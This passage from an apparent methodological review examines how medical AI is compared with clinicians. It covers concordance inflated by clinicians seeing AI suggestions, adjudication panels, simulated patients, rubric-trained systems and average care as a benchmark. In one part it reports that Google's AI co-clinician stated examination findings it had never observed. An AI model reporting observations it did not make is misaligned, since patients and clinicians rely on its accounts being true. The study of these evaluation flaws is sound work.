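Agreement between the AI and the clinician rises by 19 points, although the AI is no better and the clinician is worse. A researcher who has only the final notes sees 81% agreement and cannot tell how much of it comes from the AI's influence on the clinician.

This problem affects the largest study of this kind. Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, analysed 102,059 online visits to a practice affiliated with the American company K Health. An AI asked each patient about 25 questions and listed up to five likely diagnoses. The clinician read the list, talked to the patient by text or video and made a diagnosis. That diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and ranked first in 60.9%.

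In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) reviewed six studies, and these visits made up 99% of their evidence. They note that the agreement between the AI and the clinicians could come from a good model, clinicians adopting its suggestions, or both. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for concordance and very low for accuracy.

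Case selection also raised the figures. Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, notes that the researchers excluded 9,946 visits that ended without a specific diagnosis and 5,790 with more than one. Those are the harder cases, where agreement is difficult to define. Common, easily recognised conditions dominated the remaining visits. Bladder infections made up a fifth of them, and the AI ranked that diagnosis first 97% of the time. Without bladder infections, the AI's first choice would have matched the clinician's diagnosis in about 52% of visits instead of 61%. When the clinician diagnosed asthma, the AI listed it only a third of the time.

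K Health also retrained the model for six conditions, using new cases from the same service, and agreement on those conditions rose from 96.6% to 98.0%. The paper calls this an increase in diagnostic accuracy. But the clinicians who diagnosed the new cases had probably seen the earlier model's suggestions, so the new model may partly have learned to predict how clinicians respond to those suggestions.

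In *Mayo study*, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the results showed AI was "on par with physicians". Only one of the study's eight authors worked at the Mayo Clinic. The other seven had been employees or paid consultants of K Health, which funded the study.

### Asking a panel to judge

The usual way to get a more independent reference is to ask other clinicians to decide the case. Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues had three clinicians diagnose 220 of the visits again. They read the AI's interview with the patient but did not see its list of diagnoses, the treating clinician's diagnosis or the conversation between clinician and patient.

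All three adjudicators chose the same diagnosis in only 58% of cases, and two of the three agreed in another 33%. When at least two agreed, their diagnosis was always on the AI's list. It was the AI's first choice in 64% of those cases and the treating clinician's in 68%, a difference of eight patients. Each adjudicator matched the treating clinician in roughly 57% to 63% of cases. The AI matched the treating clinician in 61% of all visits, so it did about as well as another clinician working from the same interview.

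Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues argue that the AI had not swayed the treating clinicians much. The adjudicators, who had not seen the AI's list of diagnoses, chose one that was on it 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the treating clinicians. If the clinicians had been copying the list, they should have matched it more often than the adjudicators did. This is a reasonable argument, but the adjudicators had only the AI's interview, while the treating clinicians had also talked to the patient. Those conversations could have moved some clinicians away from the list while the AI's influence drew others towards it, leaving the overall rate about the same.

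A panel can also rate decisions for quality without naming a single right answer. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, used this method for 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital system. K Health's AI, which combines classifiers and rules and is not a language model, interviewed the patients and recommended diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Physicians could see these recommendations during the visit only by scrolling down, and no one knows how often they did. The study therefore compared the AI with physicians who may have had its help.

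Concordance between the AI and the treating clinician was only 56.8% at one service, because a match required the same diagnosis group, drug, dose, tests and referrals. Doctronic reported 99.2%, but it used a language model to judge whether the two plans were compatible. Both services handled common urgent-care complaints online, so much of the 42-point gap probably comes from how each defined a match.

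Four adjudicators, all physicians with at least ten years' experience, then rated both sets of recommendations for all 199 discordant visits and a random 85 of the 262 concordant ones. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

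The adjudicators scored the AI higher in 20.8% of cases and the physicians higher in 11.3%. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly two thirds of the AI's net lead. The physicians' typical omissions included urine tests for patients with repeated infections, so a simple reminder to order them might have closed much of the gap. The physicians did better when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, and they spared some patients unnecessary trips to the emergency department.

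The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, because its format differed from the physicians' notes. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication, although researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. The adjudicators' final scores agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But those scores came after discussion of the difficult cases. In 114 of the 199 discordant visits, the first two adjudicators gave scores more than one level apart on the four-level scale and needed a third adjudicator.

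The study also omits the cases in which the AI was unsure whether to recommend emergency care and withheld its other advice. These made up 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, and mistakes in such cases can do the most harm. Medical Economics' *Are you smarter than an AI algorithm?* (2025) reported that the AI had outperformed physicians in "diagnostic accuracy", but the adjudicators had no follow-up data to show what was wrong with the patients.

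Including some concordant visits was a good decision, because reviewing only disagreements can badly overstate the AI's accuracy. In the invented example where the clinician sees the AI's answer, the two disagree on 19 patients, and the AI is right for 7 of them. A researcher who reviewed only those 19 and assumed that every agreement was correct would credit the AI with 81 + 7 = 88 right answers. The true number is 70, because both were wrong for 18 of the 81 patients they agreed on.

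*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used expert panels as its reference and gave the 20 cases where the panels and models disagreed most to two more senior panels. This review can show that a model was right where the first panel was wrong. But the senior panels were not blind, since they saw both sets of diagnoses, and mistakes that the models shared with the first panels would not have reached them.

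Panels also take a lot of reviewers' time. If each Cedars-Sinai reviewer spent 20 minutes on a case, the 684 reviews took about 230 hours. At that rate, having three adjudicators review each of the 102,059 K Health visits would take about 100,000 hours, which helps explain why Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues stopped at 220 visits. The result is still an opinion about what the patient probably had, and panel members often disagree.

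### Waiting for the diagnosis to become clear

Later test results and specialist visits often settle questions that a panel can't. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of later evidence to evaluate AMIE, a Google system that had done well in earlier tests with patient actors. Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran the study, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded it.

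One hundred adults with non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment, while a physician watched in case of danger. The researchers analysed the 98 who then saw their clinician. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's record, including test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis.

That diagnosis was AMIE's first choice in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%. Longer lists contain the answer more often, but they leave more work for the doctor. The 90% includes eight cases in which AMIE listed a diagnosis that was very close but not exact. Without them, the figure is 82%.

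Even after eight weeks, much of the reference depended on the treating clinician's judgment. Tests had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. For 35, no test or specialist had been involved, so the final diagnosis was the clinician's own presumption. The researchers had sent the clinicians AMIE's conversation and list before the visit. In surveys, 57% of those who had been able to read them said AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did.

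*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher when the final diagnosis was only presumptive, though the difference was not statistically significant. This could be because AMIE influenced the clinicians, or because these cases were easier, since minor illnesses that clear up by themselves seldom lead to tests.

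Eight internists also compared AMIE's lists and plans with the clinicians', with three rating each case. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical, giving the top mark to 91 of the 98 against 73 of AMIE's, and more cost-effective, with 86 against 66. The clinicians had not seen AMIE's plans, so the comparison of plans is cleaner than the comparison of lists.

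To hide the source from the raters, Brodeur and colleagues had Gemini rewrite every plan in one template, with exactly two steps each for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. They also cut the two lists for each patient to the same length. This hid the source better than the Doctronic study's attempt did, but not completely. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, while random guessing would have given 42%. The rewriting also changes what the raters see. If a plan originally included five tests, the template shows at most two, and the shortened lists hide AMIE's tendency to list more possibilities. Reviewers who checked 30 rewritten outputs from each source flagged one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in AMIE's outputs, and none in the clinicians'.

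Follow-up takes time and planning. The Boston study included only established patients of the clinic, so their later care was likely to appear in its records. Hayat and colleagues could not have followed up their patients, because they had removed every link to the patients' identities. Even with follow-up, some patients never get a firm diagnosis, and those who get tests may be sicker or harder to diagnose than the rest. The clinicians who order the tests may also have read the AI's suggestions.

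### Information that only one side had

In another case from the Doctronic study, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat and an upset stomach. The AI ranked a viral infection first and strep third. During the video visit, the clinician noted that the woman's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier and that the back of the woman's throat was red, then decided to treat for strep. The reviewing physician considered neither note better.

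Whether this counts against the AI depends on its job. A model that receives a written case isn't at fault for a fact the case omits. But Doctronic interviewed the patient itself, and a good interviewer would ask someone with a sore throat whether anyone at home was ill. Either Doctronic didn't ask or the patient didn't say. It couldn't have seen the redness, though, because the consultation was a text chat.

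The clinicians in the AMIE study could examine patients, read their medical records and see AMIE's summary of the conversation, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this led AMIE to consider more possibilities and so to propose less practical and more costly plans. That may be right, but the study can't separate the effect of missing information from that of poorer judgement.

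An AI can also receive too much help from the clinician. *Artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery consultations* (Déniz, Marcè and colleagues, 2025) compared surgeons at a Barcelona hospital with Scholar GPT, a version of GPT-4, on all 81 consultations from one week. No AI company employed any of the researchers. The model received a written summary of each patient's history, examination and scan reports, drawn from the surgeons' documentation. Nine in ten visits were follow-ups, so the surgeons had already largely worked out which findings mattered.

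Two surgeons scored the model's agreement with the treating surgeon from 0 to 5, and 56.8% of cases scored 4 or 5. The descriptions of scores 1 to 4 all begin with "correct diagnosis", which in practice means the treating surgeon's, and a 5 requires complete agreement on diagnosis and treatment. The scale has no score for proposing a different diagnosis, so it could not have shown cases where the model was right and the surgeon wrong.

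Ba Srada and colleagues recommend that future studies separately record the AI's recommendation, the clinician's decisions before and after seeing it, and a diagnosis from independent adjudicators. The clinician's decision before seeing the recommendation is often missing, although it would take only a minute to write down before the AI's answer appears. This delay could matter if the AI has detected an emergency, so urgent warnings would have to appear at once. Researchers could then leave those visits out of the comparison and report how many there were.

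## Having clinicians sit the same simulated test

In one of the Doctronic visits, the clinician could see the patient's red throat but the AI could not. Researchers can remove mismatches like this by having clinicians and models consult the same simulated patients under the same limits, then scoring them all with the same rubric.

### What the design gains and loses

As in replay, the clinicians and the AI see the same patients, so neither gets harder cases. Unlike a recorded patient, a simulated one can respond to whatever the AI asks. The researchers can include as many emergencies as they like, and they know the right diagnosis because it is in the patient's profile, whereas tests had confirmed the diagnosis for fewer than half of AMIE's real patients. If the clinicians and the AI both type, raters can score the transcripts without being told who wrote them.

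Clinicians who sit a simulated test lose much of the information they normally use. They usually can't read the patient's records or do a hands-on examination, and they have no history with the patient. A family doctor might notice that a man she has treated for ten years is unusually quiet, but she couldn't recognize such a change in a simulated patient she has just met. Clinicians may also make less effort than they would with a real patient because mistakes harm no one, or more effort because researchers are watching.

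*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at Johns Hopkins University that tested psychiatric intake, the first long interview with a new patient. The pilot used simulated patients partly because several clinicians rarely interview the same real patient, which makes old transcripts hard to compare. Six clinicians typed one interview each, and GPT-4o did ten with the same two simulated patients. GPT-4o recovered 88% of ten set facts, such as whether the patient smoked or had children, and the clinicians recovered 39%. But GPT-4o drew conclusions on topics nobody had raised about twice as often as the clinicians did. It explored 33% of the safety concerns it identified, while the clinicians explored 67% of theirs.

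The clinicians had 20 minutes for an interview that routinely takes more than an hour at Johns Hopkins. Afterwards they filled in a form from memory, while GPT-4o filled in the same form from the transcript. The short interview and the reliance on memory probably lowered the clinicians' score, which was 39%. Getting clinicians to take part is also hard. Of the 21 who agreed, 12 finished, and only six sessions were usable.

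*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of written health conversations, used a simpler form of the design. Physicians wrote the next reply in a conversation, and a model graded it with a rubric that physicians had written for that conversation. Physicians working without AI scored below the newest models. Those shown replies from 2024 models improved on them, but those shown replies from April 2025 models did not. Physicians don't normally write long answers for a chatbot's users, and the test did not require anyone to find out what was wrong by asking questions. Researchers have since moved to whole consultations, as in the three studies below.

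| | AI co-clinician | *MentalHospital* | AI audiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Physicians acting | Language model, from hospital records | Language model, from teaching cases |
| Medium | Live voice and video | Text | Text |
| Clinicians | 3 primary care physicians | 8 experts, 14 trainees | 17 audiologists |
| Who scored | The physician who played the patient | AI judges, and a comparison with the record | Two of four audiologists |
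| Who did better | Clinicians | Clinicians on finding facts and diagnosing, models on stated empathy | AI |

### The AI co-clinician

Google's AI co-clinician listens, watches and speaks during a video call. One part talks to the patient, while another, the planner, follows the case in the background and tells the first what to ask or examine next. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the system with three primary care physicians, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a version without the planner. Alphabet funded the study.

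Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scripted cases. The researchers chose doctors because the roles required imitating physical signs, some visible throughout and others appearing only if the interviewer asked for the right movement. Each of the four participants in the comparison held 30 consultations, for a total of 120. The resident scored each consultation afterward on a general scale adapted from an examination for physicians and on a checklist written for that case.

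| Area of the case checklist | Physicians | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how urgent the case is | 92% | 92% | 55% |
| Asking about warning signs | 87% | 67% | 20% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 18% |

The AI co-clinician scored 67% for warning signs, more than three times GPT-Realtime's score but below the physicians' 87%. Without the physicians' score, the co-clinician's result might have looked like a success, even though it missed many signs that doctors asked about. Across the 20 cases and seven checklist areas, the physicians scored higher in 72 comparisons, the co-clinician in 19, and they tied in 49.

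Shah and colleagues describe the AI as "statistically non-inferior" to the physicians in communication and counselling, where it scored 75% and they scored 92%. Non-inferiority normally means a result is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Shah and colleagues describe no such margin, only a test for whether the scores differed. With 30 consultations on each side, a real 17-point difference can fail to reach statistical significance.

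The AI scored closer to the physicians on the general scale than on the checklists. It scored 73% for its list of possible diagnoses and 82% for its plans, while the physicians scored 84% and 90%. But it failed to screen properly for self-harm in a depression case, and in another case it told a patient to "follow my finger", although it has no finger. It also sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the diagnosis it expected. Made-up findings are easier to catch when a script sets what the patient will show.

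The scoring is the weakest part of the study. The residents playing the patients didn't know which AI they were talking to, but they did know when they were talking to a physician. Only one of them scored each consultation. In ten cases a second resident also played the patient, so Shah and colleagues could check whether the two ranked the physicians and AI systems in the same order. Agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.92 for the total checklist score but only 0.44 for empathy and −0.06 for dealing with the patient's concerns. The physicians' lead in empathy is therefore much less certain than their lead on the checklists. The video study described earlier avoided relying on the person who played the patient by having a separate panel of 20 physicians rate recordings.

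The comparison group is also narrow. All three physicians worked at two academic medical centres, and they knew the researchers were comparing them with AI. Shah and colleagues warn that ordinary doctors on an ordinary day might do worse. However, the residents could hear the physicians but not see their faces, which removed one of the ways doctors normally reassure people.

### MentalHospital's experts and models

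*MentalHospital* simulates a complete psychiatric visit, using simulated patients built from 1,193 anonymised records from six medical centres in China. The doctor, human or AI, interviews the patient by text, orders tests, writes a note, makes a diagnosis and proposes treatment. The researchers scored much of this against the original record and used AI judges for qualities such as empathy. They tested 12 models, five psychiatrists, three psychology experts and 14 medical trainees.

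The table shows some of the results, including those for two of the models. GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the measures taken from the record. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, scored highest for empathy.

| Measure | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the record uncovered in the interview | 82% | 78% | 69% | 26% |
| Tests in the record that the doctor ordered | 92% | 71% | 23% | 9% |
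| Identifying the specific disorder | 83% | 73% | 50% | 3% |
| Professional interviewing (1–5) | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 2.57 |
| Expressed empathy (1–5) | 1.22 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 2.16 |

According to the abstract, the strongest model scored 37 percentage points below the experts, averaged over five measures. That figure is for Baichuan-M2, the best medical model. GPT-5.5 was slightly closer, at about 36 points below.

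More than a third of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts comes from ordering tests. A doctor scores well on this measure by ordering what the original hospital ordered, so it has the same weakness as concordance. A model that skipped an unnecessary scan would lose points, and a psychiatrist familiar with local routines would gain them. On the other four measures, GPT-5.5 trails the experts by about 28 points. This gap is still large, and much of it concerns the patient's mental state, such as mood and disturbed thinking, where GPT-5.5 uncovered only 56% of the recorded facts.

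### The AI audiologist

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared a GPT-5-based system with 17 practising audiologists (hearing specialists) on 58 simulated cases in English and Chinese. For each case, the AI and one of the audiologists separately consulted the same simulated patient by text, giving 116 consultations. Two audiologists from a panel of four scored each transcript on 21 items, without being told who had conducted the consultation. Several of the researchers work for Orka Labs, a company in Shanghai.

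The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the humans 2.96. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases and on 20 of the 21 items, the exception being the item for not making things up. The reliability of a single rater's scores was moderate, at 0.57, but averaging two raters' scores raised it to 0.73. All four raters preferred the AI on average. Both raters judged the handling of urgent referral inappropriate in 17 of the human consultations and one of the AI's, a difference that is hard to dismiss as a matter of style.

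The AI had an advantage, though, because its developers had used the scoring rubric to train it. It practised on 73 other cases while a second model marked its consultations on the same 21 items and turned the lessons into written rules. The final system followed 19 of these rules, including ones on checking that the patient understood and acknowledging emotions, which both match rubric items. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. Li and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and note that hiding the source of each consultation from the raters doesn't solve it, because the raters used the rubric too.

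In an experiment scored by an automated judge, the rules raised GPT-5's communication score by 0.94 points. The finished AI led the human audiologists by 1.53 points on communication. The two figures come from different markers, so the exact share of the lead due to the rules is unknown, but it could be more than half. Giving the audiologists the rubric and some practice cases would make the test fairer.

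Some of the rules suit the simulation better than a clinic. One bars the AI from urging prompt care again if a specialist has already assessed a sudden symptom, and makes no exception for a patient who is getting worse. Li and colleagues say clinicians would have to revise that rule before anyone used the system with patients.

### Why the psychiatric experts scored 1.22 for empathy

In *MentalHospital*, experts with years of practice scored lower on empathy than trainees and every model in the results table. The experts may have lacked warmth, or the rubric may reward stated sympathy. The simulated test could also explain the score, since the experts may have seen no reason to comfort a computer program or been unable to use their normal tone of voice.

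The results give some support to the idea that the rubric rewards stated sympathy. In a published example, a patient reports anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside, an important question if the patient may be hallucinating. The judge gave this 1 out of 5 for empathy. Qwen3-14B said how frightening that sounded, told the patient they were not alone and asked them to say more, and scored 4. Over the interview, GPT-5.5 uncovered 90% of the recorded facts and Qwen3-14B uncovered 7.5%. MedGemma-4B, which scored highest for empathy, had the lowest scores for professional interviewing and for identifying the disorder.

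The written rubric lists stock phrases of comfort as a sign of the lowest level. The judge gave Qwen3-14B a 4, which suggests that it scores more generously than the rubric's wording implies. The researchers also trained the judge only on conversations by AI doctors. They then checked it against experts on 40 cases, all of them AI responses on which three experts had agreed unanimously. Its scores for short messages typed by human psychiatrists are therefore untested.

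Typing may also matter. The AI audiologist's largest lead was in communication, and the item with the biggest gap covered things like a written plan, which a chatbot produces easily. The human doctors did best on empathy in the AI co-clinician study, the only one of the three in which they spoke. That comparison is weak evidence because the studies used different rubrics and models, and the actors in Google's study knew who was human.

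Recordings of the same eight experts with their own patients could settle some of this. Suppose human raters listened to five sessions by each expert and scored them on the same empathy rubric. If the experts averaged about 3, the test conditions would probably explain their 1.22. If they again scored close to 1, either they show little warmth in ordinary practice or the rubric does not capture the warmth they show. Asking the patients whether they felt understood would help distinguish these two explanations. With hour-long sessions and two raters for each, the listening would take 80 hours, which is modest for a study that already involves 22 clinicians and trainees.

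The models' scores also need checking, since actors may be easier to impress than patients. Shah and colleagues note that AMIE's real patients rated its empathy considerably lower than patient actors had.

### Using real conversations to check the simulated patients

These tests depend on how well the simulated patients imitate real ones. The first version of the Johns Hopkins patient invented medical history and changed it during the interview. Shi and colleagues then gave it about 200 written memories to draw on, and in the pilot it contradicted its profile on only two of 20 points. But a simulated patient can be consistent and still confide far more readily than a frightened person would.

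*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to test whether its simulated patients are realistic. The benchmark runs 125 configurations of 33 models through conversations with 200 simulated patients, 160 of whom are at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Vowels and colleagues compared these patients with real users in 50 voice conversations with Amanda, an AI mental health chatbot. They split what the users and the simulated patients said into chunks of about 20 words and used a language model to measure how similar the chunks were in meaning. The two sets overlapped substantially, and they conclude that the simulated patients are realistic.

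That conclusion is too strong for most of the benchmark. People at risk could not continue in the studies that produced the Amanda conversations, so the real side of the comparison contains no risk cases. The check therefore provides little evidence about the 160 patients who matter most for safety. A suicidal person may hint at the danger, deny it when asked and mention it again ten minutes later. Similarity to people without suicidal thoughts cannot show that a simulation does this convincingly.

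The comparison also has no reference value for judging how close the simulated conversations are to real ones. The average distance between a simulated chunk and its closest real counterpart was between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0 means that the two have the same meaning. Vowels and colleagues could have split the real conversations in half and measured the distance between the halves, to show how close two groups of real people are to each other. Comparing short chunks also can't show whether a simulated patient opens up at a believable pace or withdraws after a clumsy question. Since the real users were talking to an AI, the check can't show how patients talk to a human clinician.

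GPT-5.5 scored 99 out of 100 overall, and Claude Fable 5 scored 96 on the measure that concentrates on risk. If the simulated patients reveal danger too easily, those scores are too high. Clinicians rated 151 transcripts to calibrate the AI judge but did not take the test themselves, so there are no human scores for judging whether it is easy. Conversations from a crisis text service, used with the users' consent, would be a much better match for the high-risk patients, and scoring the counsellors' replies could supply the missing human scores.

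## How good ordinary practice is, and whether it can be the standard

The adjudicators who reviewed the Cedars-Sinai urgent-care visits rated about a fifth of the physicians' recommendations inadequate or potentially harmful. An AI that did as well as those physicians would also have about a fifth of its recommendations rated this way. Whether matching clinicians is enough therefore depends on how good their care is. Researchers have measured this by checking care against written recommendations or by sending clinicians people who pose as patients with scripted illnesses.

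### How much recommended care patients get

The best-known measurement of ordinary practice is *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003). The researchers telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas and asked to copy their medical records for the previous two years. They obtained records for 6,712 people, and nurses checked these against 439 indicators of good care, such as screening for problem drinking or prescribing a drug to prevent clots after a stroke. Staff physicians had drafted the indicators from guidelines and research, and panels of nine experts had removed those they did not consider valid.

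The patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care overall, 78.7% for cataracts and 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Clinicians did worst at the parts of care that consist of talking, which an AI clinician would take over. They gave recommended medication 68.6% of the time, but asked recommended history questions 43.4% of the time and gave recommended advice or counselling 18.3% of the time.

Some of the shortfall comes from incomplete records. Only 15% of the elderly participants had a flu vaccination in their records, but 85% said they had received one, and McGlynn and colleagues used such answers to correct some of the scores. They estimate that another method might have given results up to 10 points higher. The analysis included only 37% of the eligible adults. California Healthline's *About 55% of U.S. Patients Receive Recommended Care, Rand Study Finds* quotes a commentary by Earl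 Steinberg of Johns Hopkins University, who warned against taking the result to mean that patients have a 50-50 chance of adequate care, though he agreed that quality was considerably lower than it should be.

These records are more than 25 years old, but later Australian studies in the CareTrack programme, which uses the same approach, gave similar results. *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* reports that care in 2021 met 53.2% of the indicators that applied. *The quality of preventive care for pre-school aged children*, which covers 976 children at 80 general practices, reports 43.3%, with a wide margin of error (30.5% to 56.7%). The patients and indicators differ too much to show whether care has improved since the 1990s.

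Any comparison between an AI's score and such a percentage should allow for how the researchers collected their data. An AI's transcript contains every question it asked, while a doctor's notes leave many out, so a 10-point lead for the AI could come entirely from the gaps in the notes. The mix of indicators matters too. In the American study, history-taking accounted for more than a third of the occasions on which an indicator applied. A system that asked every recommended question, and otherwise did just what the clinicians did, would have scored roughly 75% overall, about 20 points more than they did. Asking questions is easy for software, so an AI could beat the human average on this list without choosing treatments any better.

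### Undercover patients

Records can also make care look better than it was. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites research that used unannounced standardized patients, actors who visit clinics under cover. Nearly a third of the physical examination steps that clinicians recorded for these visits never took place.

*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes how the method works in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers recruit local people and train them to present the same case to many clinicians, who don't know which patients are actors. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study in rural China, five women trained for about two weeks and learned set phrases for refusing invasive procedures.

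When actors pose as patients, researchers can judge the care against a known illness. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that earlier studies in India could not compare the care patients received with the care they needed, because nobody could be sure the original diagnosis was right. Actors can misremember a visit, a problem that a hidden recording would solve. McGlynn and colleagues cite a comparison of actors' reports with audio recordings of the same visits, in which about two thirds of the disagreements came from actors reporting care that was not on the tape.

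*Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) used actors to test whether doctors in the United States notice circumstances in a patient's life that should change the treatment. UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care* gives an example from Weiner. A patient's diabetes is out of control because he has lost his health insurance and can't afford his medicine. A doctor who raises the dose is following the protocol for poorly controlled diabetes, but the patient can't afford the higher dose either.

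The actors made nearly 400 visits to more than 100 internists, presenting several versions of four scenarios. When a case required only following guidelines, the doctors' plans were error-free 73% of the time. This fell to 22% when the plan also had to fit the patient's circumstances, and to 9% when the case had a medical complication as well.

These results cause two problems for a benchmark. A rubric based only on guidelines will give full marks for raising the dose. If the cases include such circumstances, the human baseline may be so low that an AI can beat it and still give most of these patients an unsuitable plan.

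### What clinicians know and what they do

Many clinicians could give better care than they do. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, a study that sent actors to private health providers in two cities, calls the difference between what providers know and what they do the know-do gap. Its researchers had found a large gap in earlier work, so they prefer undercover actors to written tests, which can only show what a clinician would do on paper. The method is now widespread. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) draws on 3,086 visits by actors in India, China, South Africa and Kenya.

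Lack of time is one likely cause. According to California Healthline, James Martin, then president of the American Academy of Family Physicians, cited research finding that an average visit would last 90 minutes instead of 15 to 20 if doctors followed every recommended step. Money is another likely cause. Peters, a law professor, points out in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024) that some clinics press doctors to see more patients or skip costly referrals, and that physicians who own a laboratory order far more tests than those who don't.

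Simulated tests mostly show what clinicians can do, and undercover visits show what they usually do. Recordings made with the clinician's knowledge probably fall between the two. Physicians' routine and unhurried replies differed in a similar way in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. An AI that scored midway between those two kinds of reply would be better than usual practice but worse than what doctors can do.

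A model doesn't get tired or fall behind schedule, so it has fewer reasons than a doctor to perform below its ability. But it may still do worse with real patients than with simulated ones.

### The argument from practice to standard

People who treat the human average as a pass mark rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Society licenses clinicians and trusts them with patients.
2. Their average performance is therefore acceptable.
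3. An AI that matches this average is therefore acceptable.

Licensing is a weak reason to accept average performance as the standard. The training and examinations behind a licence are evidence of what clinicians know, which can differ a lot from what they do (the know-do gap). Licensing also sets a minimum for each clinician, which doesn't establish how good the average is. Patients' trust depends partly on protections around the clinician, such as colleagues who notice mistakes, follow-up visits and the right to sue. Patients may also put up with average care because nobody offers them anything better. Average performance can even fall below a profession's own standard, as the community therapists' mean score on the CTRS does.

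Even if the average is acceptable, an AI with the same average can still be worse, because averages don't show how errors are spread among patients. Suppose 10,000 patients have a warning sign of serious illness, and each clinician misses it a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Clinicians miss 1,000 patients at first, and if those patients all see a second clinician, 100 remain undiagnosed. If a model also misses a tenth of the patients, but always those who describe the symptom in a particular way, all 1,000 remain undiagnosed after a second consultation with the same model.

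Updates add a further risk. Suppose each yearly version of a model has a one in ten chance of a fault that makes it miss every patient with the sign, and otherwise misses none. The model still misses 10% of these patients on average over the long run, but in a year with the fault it misses all 10,000, while clinicians miss close to 1,000 every year.

Real clinicians do share errors. Peters recalls that cancer surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades and were so sure of the operation that they delayed the trials that would have shown it was no better than less drastic surgery. Peters also notes that doctors can take as much as a decade to adopt a practice that everyone agrees is better, while a developer can correct a shared error in a model for every user at once, if someone notices the fault. The difference between a model and a profession is therefore smaller than in the invented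 example, but a benchmark that reports only an average can't show how large it is. Researchers could measure it by giving the same cases to several copies of the model and several clinicians, then counting how often all the copies fail on the same patient and how often all the clinicians do.

An average also hides differences between places and conditions. Among the Australian care homes, the share of indicators met ranged from 34.1% to 66.4%, so an AI that met 55% would do better than the average home but worse than the best ones. By condition, the homes met 81.3% of the indicators for bladder and bowel care and 12.2% of those for depression, although the depression figure is imprecise. An AI that met 55% in every area would score slightly higher than staff overall, but it would do much better for residents with depression and much worse for those with bladder or bowel problems.

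### The care patients can actually get

The argument is better without the claim that average care is good. For the many patients who can't see an average clinician, an AI only has to be better than a long wait, a poor clinician or no one. If regulators demanded more than any human achieves, they would keep useful tools from these people. For example, the best model, the routine replies and the physicians with unlimited time would all have failed an 80% pass mark on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

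In a hypothetical region, half the patients see clinicians and get 55% of recommended care, and the other half see no one and get none, so the average patient gets 27.5%. An AI that provides 45% is worse than the clinicians, but if the second group used it, the average would rise to 50%. A rule that an AI must match the clinicians would exclude this one and keep the average at 27.5%.

This is a strong argument for offering the AI to people who have no clinician, but a weaker one for offering it to everyone. If the region's clinics replaced their clinicians with the AI because it was cheaper, every patient would get 45%. The regional average would still be higher than before the AI arrived, but patients who used to have clinicians would drop from 55% to 45%. What patients can "actually get" also depends on what health services choose to fund, so the availability of a cheap substitute may make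 the alternative worse.

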